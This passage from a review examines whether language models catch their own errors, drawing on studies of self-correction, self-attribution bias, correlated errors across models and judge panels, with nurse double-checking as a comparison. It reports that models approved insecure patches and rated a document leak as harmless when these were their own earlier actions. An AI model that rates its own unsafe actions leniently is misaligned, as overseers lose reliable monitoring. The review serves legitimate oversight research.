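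*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month study of single-checking on six wards in three hospital trusts in England. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be able to ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, without asking for the whole check to be repeated. Observers will record errors before and after the change to single-checking. The study is too small to compare error rates reliably and is meant to prepare for a randomised trial.

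That later trial will test whether single-checking is non-inferior, meaning that it does not raise the error rate by more than a margin fixed in advance. The choice of margin matters because an increase that seems acceptable for vitamins or skin creams might not be acceptable for intravenous opioids. A trial that counts all errors together could also miss a rise in the few that are fatal. Single-checking will remain largely untested for chemotherapy, one of the treatments for which ISMP most wants a second nurse, because the unit in Michigan kept its double checks for those drugs and the English study excludes cancer wards.

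## Do AI models miss their own mistakes more than others'?

ISMP recommends having a second person check work partly because people find other people's errors more easily than their own. Language models also accept much of their own faulty work, and there are three likely explanations. The model may accept most of what it reads, whoever wrote it. It may favour its own work or work that resembles it. Or it may lack the knowledge needed to spot the error. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty may write that date and later accept it.

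All three predict that self-review will miss many errors, but they differ on other points:

| If the model... | Does it accept its own errors more often than other models' errors? | Does it catch the same error when it seems to come from someone else? | Does it repeat the error when it solves the problem again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| is lenient towards everything | No | No | Not necessarily |
| favours its own work | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
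| lacks the knowledge | Yes, if other models make different errors | No | Usually |

A model can therefore accept its own errors more often than others' without being biased towards its own work. Two models with different knowledge make different mistakes, and each can detect some of the other's.

Researchers first studied failed correction and favouritism separately. Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that a model's attempts to correct its own reasoning can fail without outside feedback on whether the answer is right. In the same year, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for it. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. This has made models much more likely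 to correct themselves midway through an answer, but there is less evidence that it has made them more impartial when judging their own work.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors uncorrected even when they are able to correct them. Tsui paired each question with a wrong answer or faulty solution, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own reply as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. In one example, the error was 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the sum when it came from the user, so it knew the right answer, but when the sum was in its own reply, it stopped there without comment.

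The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 solutions in which a language model had really gone wrong. Tsui defines the blind-spot rate as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. For example, one small model got 90.6% of the trivial questions right when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own reply. Its rate is 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%.

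Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, the average rate was 64.5%, meaning that models recovered nearly two-thirds less often when the error was in their own reply than when it was in a user's message. The rate measures this relative drop, not the share of their own errors that the models missed. A model that recovers from 10% of users' errors and 5% of its own has a rate of 50%, as does one that recovers from 90% and 45%. These errors are not blind spots in Han's sense, which are errors that a checker accepts every time, because the models could catch them in users' messages.

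Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind-spot rate by 89.3% on average. It brought ordinary models close to versions that reason at length, as these accuracies with the error in the model's own reply show:

| Model | Ordinary version | Ordinary version with "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: DeepSeek-R1) | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
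| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The two Qwen3 versions are the same model with its reasoning mode off and on, so it already had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Reasoning models generally had blind-spot rates close to zero. Some had negative rates, meaning they recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from the user's.

Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary models, the typical example contained no words that might signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind-spot rate by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors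 even though more than 98% of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

Tsui also looked inside two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The numbers that represent the text there differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. When Tsui shifted those numbers towards their values for a user's error, the models corrected more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in that direction, so it must work mainly in another way.

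These tests measure whether a model corrects itself without being asked to check its work. Asking it to check might have some of the same effect as "Wait". Every item contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The planted errors were also unusually easy to correct. When Tsui took real errors that models had failed to correct and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or something else may have stopped them from using it. Changing the apparent source of an error therefore helps much less with a model's real mistakes than one might expect from the 64.5% figure.

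### When a model judges what it has just done

Developers often ask an agent whether its last action was correct or safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer this question. The models rated actions in the conversation where they had produced them, either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. The study compared these ratings with ratings of the same actions in a new conversation, where the action appeared in the user's message.

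In one test, models wrote code changes (patches) to fix real reported faults, then rated each patch for correctness. The project's tests showed which patches worked. When models gave their ratings in a new conversation, they rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they answered a follow-up question in the same conversation, and to 89% when they rated the patch in the reply that contained it. In both cases, the models raised their ratings mainly for failing patches. The 99% figure suggests that most of these failures were easy to recognise, so the test provides little evidence about subtle ones.

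In another test, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to do something insecure, and kept the cases where it followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when they judged it as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

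The model and the action are the same in both conditions, so neither general leniency nor missing knowledge can explain the change. Favouritism can explain it, but telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. When Khullar and colleagues put a patch in the user's message and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Putting another model's patch in the checker's own earlier turn often had little effect too. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself and the patch appeared in its own earlier turn.

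This pattern can mislead a developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of examples from other sources, because the checker may do worse on work it has just produced. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias. However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and don't know how large the effect would be after an agent had worked for hours.

### Wrong answers about medical images

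*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models check their own answers without showing them the earlier conversation or saying who wrote the answers. Its audit, VeriMap, covers six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and five sets of questions about medical images. All six are open models and small by current standards, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered the questions. A fresh session of the same model then saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

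On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, with individual models ranging from 46% to 92%. The paper's averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so a verdict of "correct" carried very little information. Under the Odds Law, that verdict multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.14 (81/71). If 41% of answers are initially right, about 44% of the accepted ones are right.

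Much of this is leniency toward answers in general. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4, one of the six models, had accepted one answer to a question but also had a different one. When they proposed the second answer instead, Phi-4 accepted that one too in 187 cases. The two answers were yes and no in 68 of the 255 cases, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models were especially likely to accept their own errors by having all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, which gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the analysis allowed for some checkers being more lenient than others and some models' errors being more convincing to every checker. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, where 1 would mean no difference. A checker that accepts half of other models'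 wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

### Favouritism or missing knowledge

Those odds ratios fit both favouritism and missing knowledge. To help separate the two, Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with 600 right and 600 wrong answers. If a model simply favoured its own work, it should favour its right and wrong answers equally. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The difference between the two gaps was 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

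So the preference was stronger for errors on average, but the difference came from three of the six models. For the other three, it was close to zero or negative. No single model's result was statistically significant when the researchers compared odds.

A checker with no favouritism could produce both the 10.5-point preference for its own right answers and the preference for its own wrong ones, so neither is clear evidence of favouritism. Suppose a checker works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches it. It will accept its own right answers, but reject another model's right answer whenever it gets the question wrong itself. It will favour its own wrong answers by a wider margin, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models agree more often when they are right.

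A more direct test was to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was known to be wrong, the second attempt made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers puts this figure at 75.7%, with 8.3% of the second attempts correct and the other 16.0% wrong in a different way or unclear. Favouritism can't explain the repeated errors, because the model couldn't see its earlier answer. These models often misread the image in the same way both times.

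In 194 cases where the dataset marked the relevant region of the image, Jin and colleagues directed the models to it by outlining it or cropping the image to it. The models then accepted fewer answers overall but did not become reliably better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Models often made mistakes even when they had the missing fact. In another test, they had to judge claims about where a marked region lay in an image, such as in the left or right half. They judged correctly in 48% of attempts without help and in 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question. Supplying the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, did not help. Because the models still failed so often when given the deciding number, they must have some weakness besides missing knowledge, such as general leniency or difficulty using the number.

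### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues designed a repair called MirageCheck, which turns the check into a narrow question about the image. It uses the same model throughout, in fresh sessions, and applies only to answers that the ordinary check has accepted. The steps differ in what the model can see:

| Step | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Solve again | The image and the original question | A rival answer |
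| Contrast | Both answers, but not the image | A neutral question that would decide between them |
| Measure | The image and the neutral question, but neither answer | A description of what the image shows |
| Bind | That description and both answers, in random order and unlabelled | The answer that the description supports |

Suppose the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and the rival places it in the right. Contrast might produce the question "On which side is the shadow?" Measure answers this question without access to either proposed answer. Bind then matches Measure's observation to one of the two answers, without any indication of which is the original. MirageCheck lets the acceptance stand if Bind picks the original answer and withdraws it otherwise.

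The rival answer serves only to identify what to look for. It does not count as a vote, which matters because the model so often repeats its own error.

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also accepted fewer right ones. The first two rows of this table come from the paper's averages for the six models, and the third is an illustrative calculation:

| | Ordinary self-review | MirageCheck |
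|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 71% | 45% |
| Right answers accepted | 81% | 64% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right, if 41% are right to begin with | 44% | 50% |

The paper's averages by dataset are somewhat more favourable, with MirageCheck accepting 40% of wrong answers. The best alternative that Jin and colleagues tested, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer, accepted 59%. Even with MirageCheck, half of the accepted answers in this example would be wrong. On the hardest set of questions, MirageCheck was no better than ordinary self-review at separating right answers from wrong ones when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one counted equally.

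MirageCheck also needs about nine calls to the model for each answer. To see whether extra calls alone would help, the researchers compared it with a majority vote among nine ordinary checks on the same answers. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. But this was a weak test, because the researchers had set the models to minimise random variation, so the nine checks would have given much the same verdict.

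A better control withdrew an acceptance whenever a second attempt at the question gave a different answer. On one dataset, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 65%, while MirageCheck reduced it to 40%, so the narrow question adds something that a second attempt alone does not. Hiding the answers while the model examines the image contributes only a small part of the benefit. When Jin and colleagues revealed the answers at that step, false acceptances rose by three percentage points.

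### When the verdict becomes feedback

An agent may use the result of a check to revise its work, so a false acceptance can affect every later attempt. Jin and colleagues tested this over five rounds. In each round, a fresh session judged the current answer, and the model saw the verdict and explanation before it answered again.

With ordinary self-review, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Self-review wrongly accepted 88% of the initially wrong answers at least once. Depending on the dataset, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up correct, and at least two-thirds ended up wrong and accepted.

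MirageCheck cut the share with at least one false acceptance to 43%. It prevented the loop from making the answers worse, but final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Detecting more errors was not enough to improve accuracy, because the model still had to find the right answer and the check supplied no new medical knowledge. MirageCheck also did little for MedGemma, one of the six models, which received more false acceptances than it had with ordinary checks on three of the five datasets.

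### How far the results carry over to stronger models

We can't assume the 71% figure holds for the best current models. Even among the six small models, the rate varied by a factor of two, and it depended heavily on the task. The five models Jin and colleagues tested accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones.

Tsui's 64.5% also comes from a kind of model that is going out of use. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a rate of 41.4%, and models that reason at length had rates near zero. The leading models now reason at length, so they probably correct many mistakes that the 14 models in Tsui's study would have left in.

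We have better reason to expect that models will remain lenient towards their own work. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in leading models from 2025, and allowing them to reason for longer did not reliably remove it. But the newest models tested date from August 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

Missing knowledge should become less common as models improve, but it may account for a larger share of the errors that remain. A model that reasons at length corrects many of its careless mistakes before it answers, so when it reviews its work later, most of the errors left are ones that survived that reasoning. If the model was confidently wrong about a fact or misread an instruction, asking it to look again may well produce the same answer. A developer can measure this by collecting wrong answers from several current models, hiding which model wrote each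 one, and having every model judge all of them, as Jin and colleagues did. Having each model solve the same problems again, without seeing its first answer, would then show how many of its accepted errors it repeats.

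## Does a fresh session or a different model help?

Starting a fresh session is the easiest way to separate the checker from the doer, because it takes only one more call to a model the developer already uses. A model from another provider usually takes a little more work to set up, and a panel requires a separate call for each judge.

### A fresh session of the same model

Song reported in *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026) that a model reviews its work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all, and reviewed every piece three times under each of several conditions.

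Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of reported problems that match a planted error:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Suppose a piece has five planted errors, and a review reports four problems, two of which are planted errors. The review's precision is 50%, its detection rate is 40%, and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer that reports everything has low precision, and one that reports only its surest finding has a low detection rate, so neither gets a good F1.

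In the first of the three runs, F1 was 37.2% in fresh sessions and 25.7% in the original ones, a significant difference. Song had tested only this run for significance but stated that the ranking held in all three. In the second run, however, the original session did better, by 28.6% to 25.0%. Song excluded the third run after rechecking the records. In that run, 92% of the problems attributed to the same-session reviewer appeared word for word in the script that created the results files, and Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output.

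In the reanalysis, published in October, F1 was 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for the original ones. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The fresh sessions found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1% compared with 28.3%) but also reported fewer problems that matched none of them. Their F1 advantage would have been statistically significant if the doubtful run had been included.

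One of the original findings held up. When Claude reviewed its work a second time in the original session, with its first review still in view, F1 was 21.7%, significantly lower than in a fresh session. This gives developers some reason to start a new session for a second review.

The experiment may understate what a fresh session can do. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation didn't contain the reasoning behind them, whereas it would if an agent had misread "over £100". Many of the fresh reviews in the first run were also in English, while the program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords. The comparison also tests more than the effect of the session, because only the same-session reviewer had the original request. In a third condition, a fresh session that did receive the request scored just 23.8%.

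### A second opinion from another model

Song's October study gave the same 30 pieces to three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 for a single review, about 32%, but this was not significantly better than the 28.6% for a fresh Claude session.

The results for pairs of reviews were clearer. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference between the two pairs, 14 percentage points, was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

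After the first Claude review, 94 errors remained. A second Claude review found 8 of them, whereas GPT-5.4 found 29. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those Claude had missed, which gives a rough estimate of 28% for the degree of dependence. For two Claude reviews, the estimate is around 60%.

This is weaker evidence for using a different model than it looks, because GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. It found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. If ability explains the whole gain, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Still, using a different model may have some value, since Claude, apparently the weaker reviewer,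 added at least as much to GPT-5.4's first review as a second GPT-5.4 review did.

Song can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of the reviewer's ability, because Claude wrote all the work and each outside reviewer differed from Claude in both respects. A better experiment would have several models write the work and have every model review all of it. If using a different model matters, GPT-5.4 should lose some of its advantage when it reviews its own work.

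The Claude reviews also varied a lot. The three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used one of the best combinations. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The baseline records are weak too. Each outside review has a model identifier, a duration and its own timestamp, but the 360 Claude reviews survive only as summaries that the session running the experiment wrote into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song treats the remaining Claude records as unverified. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer files, but that doesn't prove it had no access to them.

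The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. A fresh Claude session had the highest score on programs, while every outside condition beat every Claude condition on tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside reviewers also made mistakes of their own. By a keyword count, about 9% of their false reports came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these claimed that a tool or feature did not exist.

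A much larger comparison also favours different models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

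The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length have already done much of their checking before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in 1–2% of those from two older families.

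Strong checkers may catch more errors in other families' work partly because many of those answers come from weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch. But Jin and colleagues accounted for how convincing each model's errors were and still found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Switching models helps less if the new model makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens across more than 350 models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

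On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Shared errors can make a check much less effective. Suppose a checker accepts only answers that match its own, and it gets half of the questions the doer got wrong wrong too. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the doer's errors. If they chose at random among three wrong options, it would accept about 17%.

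Models from the same developer matched more often than models from different developers, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the Hugging Face figure is also adjusted for other features such as a shared base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

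Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. The measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

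For example, if two independent models each get 70% of four-option questions right, both are right on 49% of questions and they choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so chance agreement is 52%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The scale works like the degree of dependence, with 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answer, but it can also be negative if models agree less often than chance. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also detects when two models are unsure in the same way.

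Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This held for all nine judges tested, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the models they judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% correct, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

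Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, using another developer's model as a second check will provide less independence as models improve.

Both studies are limited by their use of multiple-choice questions. Their chance calculations assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but question writers often include one that looks right. Two models may both choose it without having learned the error from the same source. Neither study establishes why the errors overlap. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

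### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel asks several models to judge the same item and takes the majority verdict. If their errors are correlated, the votes provide less information than the number of judges suggests. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and every judge counts in full. If all the judges err on exactly the same items, ρ is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent judges divides the variance by *n*, but correlation makes the variance 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times larger than that.

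Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At this correlation, five judges are worth 1.95 independent votes and 21 are worth 2.38. Adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

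All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model clearly beat the panel.

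That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best model using the correct answers. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so a developer who did not know which model to trust would still have gained 4.5 points from the vote. The items were also unusually ambiguous, since a third of them came from those on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the same calculation for human judges gave 5.79 effective votes, well above the models' ceiling.

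Two other studies used the same formula. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open models, each given two different prompts. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models check whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. They used seven models from different developers with three prompts each, making 21 configurations.

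| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, seven models with three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

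The three leading models in the third row came from different developers, yet they shared an error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were also far more accurate than the small models, at 92% compared with 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%. The small models' errors were less correlated but much more frequent.

A high effective number of votes does not guarantee a good verdict. Adding small models and three Gemini models to the three leading models raised the effective number from 1.41 to 3.83 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second set of examples, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the leading models alone.

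Correlated votes can still be useful. The majority vote of the panel of 21 was right about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for an average configuration and 92% for the best one. These figures are somewhat biased in the panel's favor, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. An expert who audited 400 of those labels rejected 3%.

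In the same study, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Each family contributed only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between one model's errors under different prompts. Changing the model made errors less alike than rewording the prompt did. As judges, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

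Switching to another developer's model may help less when all the models are strong. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The best models may now be so similar that it hardly matters which company made them, at least on this task.

Counting each vote as separate evidence also overstates the certainty of a result. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on batches of 100 examples. In up to 28% of batches, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each example once did not.

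### Stronger doers make subtler errors

A checker can also miss errors because they are well hidden, even if it would not have made them itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions. The checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B and the checker come from the same developer, which may have widened the gap, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend.

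The cause seems to lie in the solutions rather than the problems. Zhou and colleagues compared the doers only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, and checkers were not consistently worse at detecting errors on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

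*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found the same trend when the doer and checker came from different developers. The checker was always OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the doers were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On school mathematics, the checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest version and 55% of those from a version with 28 times as many parameters. The rate levelled off among the largest versions.

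*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult open-ended mathematics. All three caught errors by Claude, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 caught a larger share of its own errors than of Gemini's, so a model's tendency to overlook its own errors does not always have a larger effect than the strength of the model that did the work.

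A stronger doer can deliver better work after the check even if the checker catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a weak doer gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and the checker catches 68% of these errors. The check removes about 27 errors and leaves about 13. If a strong doer gets 10 wrong and the checker catches 17%, the check removes fewer than two and leaves about 8. A detection rate measured on last year's doer may therefore be much too high for this year's.

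### What a cheap checker costs

Companies can save money by having a cheap model answer every question and using an expensive model only when a checker rejects the answer. Rajput and colleagues tested this arrangement on hard math problems, using a small model that got 39% of them wrong. As the checker, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, accepted only 5% and 9%.

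GPT-4.1 sent 46% of all answers to the expensive model. Rajput and colleagues take this to mean that a good checker cancels the savings, but most of the expense came from using a doer that was so often wrong. Even a perfect checker would have sent 39% of the answers, because that many were wrong. GPT-4.1's false rejections, about 15% of the right answers, added only 9 percentage points.

A cheap checker's failures can also go unnoticed when the same checker is used to measure the error rate. In a separate experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a doer on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. When they used GPT-4o-mini to estimate the share of delivered answers that were wrong, the estimate stayed near 3%. The true share ranged from 14% to 32%, partly because the retraining made the doer worse. This was a single training run, but the gap was far too large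 to be sampling error. A developer can find such a gap only by grading some of the accepted answers in another way.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not make up for that model's weak ability. In Song's October study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. But a stronger checker does not always help either. Zhou and colleagues found that when the model being checked was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o added little more than a small Qwen model, and neither improved the results much.

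### Omissions

Both people and models are worse at noticing that something is missing than that something is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation, written by a model, of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the explanation contained an error. Some explanations were sound. The researchers had altered the others by removing an important step or by adding a contradiction or an invented detail. Six models did the same task.

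| Explanation | People who reported an error | Models that reported it (range across six) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 16% of the sound explanations, so they were worse at spotting omissions than the 39% suggests. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Omissions still matter in practice, because they were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in explanations the models wrote without interference.

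Asking again did not solve the problem. In a test with five separate checks of each explanation, a single check caught a missing step 28% of the time. Five independent checks would together have caught about 81% of the omissions, but these five caught only 42%. Repeated checks may keep missing the rest.

Changing the model may not help much. In Song's October study, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors and a fresh Claude session found 48%. For missing functionality, the figures were only 21% and 19%.

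Telling the checker what to look for had a much larger effect, as it did for the Toronto nurses whose new checklist mentioned the patient's identity. A model asked only to find errors detected 31% of the missing steps, and it detected 79% when the prompt listed the possible types of error. With either prompt, it wrongly objected to 20% of the sound explanations. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then objected to half of the sound explanations.

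## Can a check rest on different evidence?

Most of the AI reviewers described so far had only the work itself, sometimes the original request, and what they had learned in training. A second reader of the same material can catch a slip, but misleading material may mislead that reader too. Whaley and Kelly's advice on nuclear operators suggests an alternative. They say one error stops leading to the next when new information changes how someone understands the situation.

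In the count of objects in orbit, for example, more programs built on the same faulty definitions would only have produced more matching counts. A different record, the objects' full histories, was needed to expose the error.

New evidence can come from several places, and each leaves some errors untouched:

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Crashes, and outputs that differ from a known right answer | Wrong outputs that nobody recognises as wrong, and inputs nobody tries |
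| Querying the real system | Whether a record, file or button exists and works | Whether it is what the user wanted |
| Scanning a barcode | A drug or patient that doesn't match the order | An order that is itself wrong |
| Machine-checked proof | Any breach of the stated property, for every input the proof covers | Whatever the stated property leaves out |

A nurse can't prime a barcode scanner by saying "5 units" first. But the scanner raised no alarm over the tenfold insulin overdose, because the order itself was wrong. The nurse's later blood test gave her evidence that did not depend on the order.

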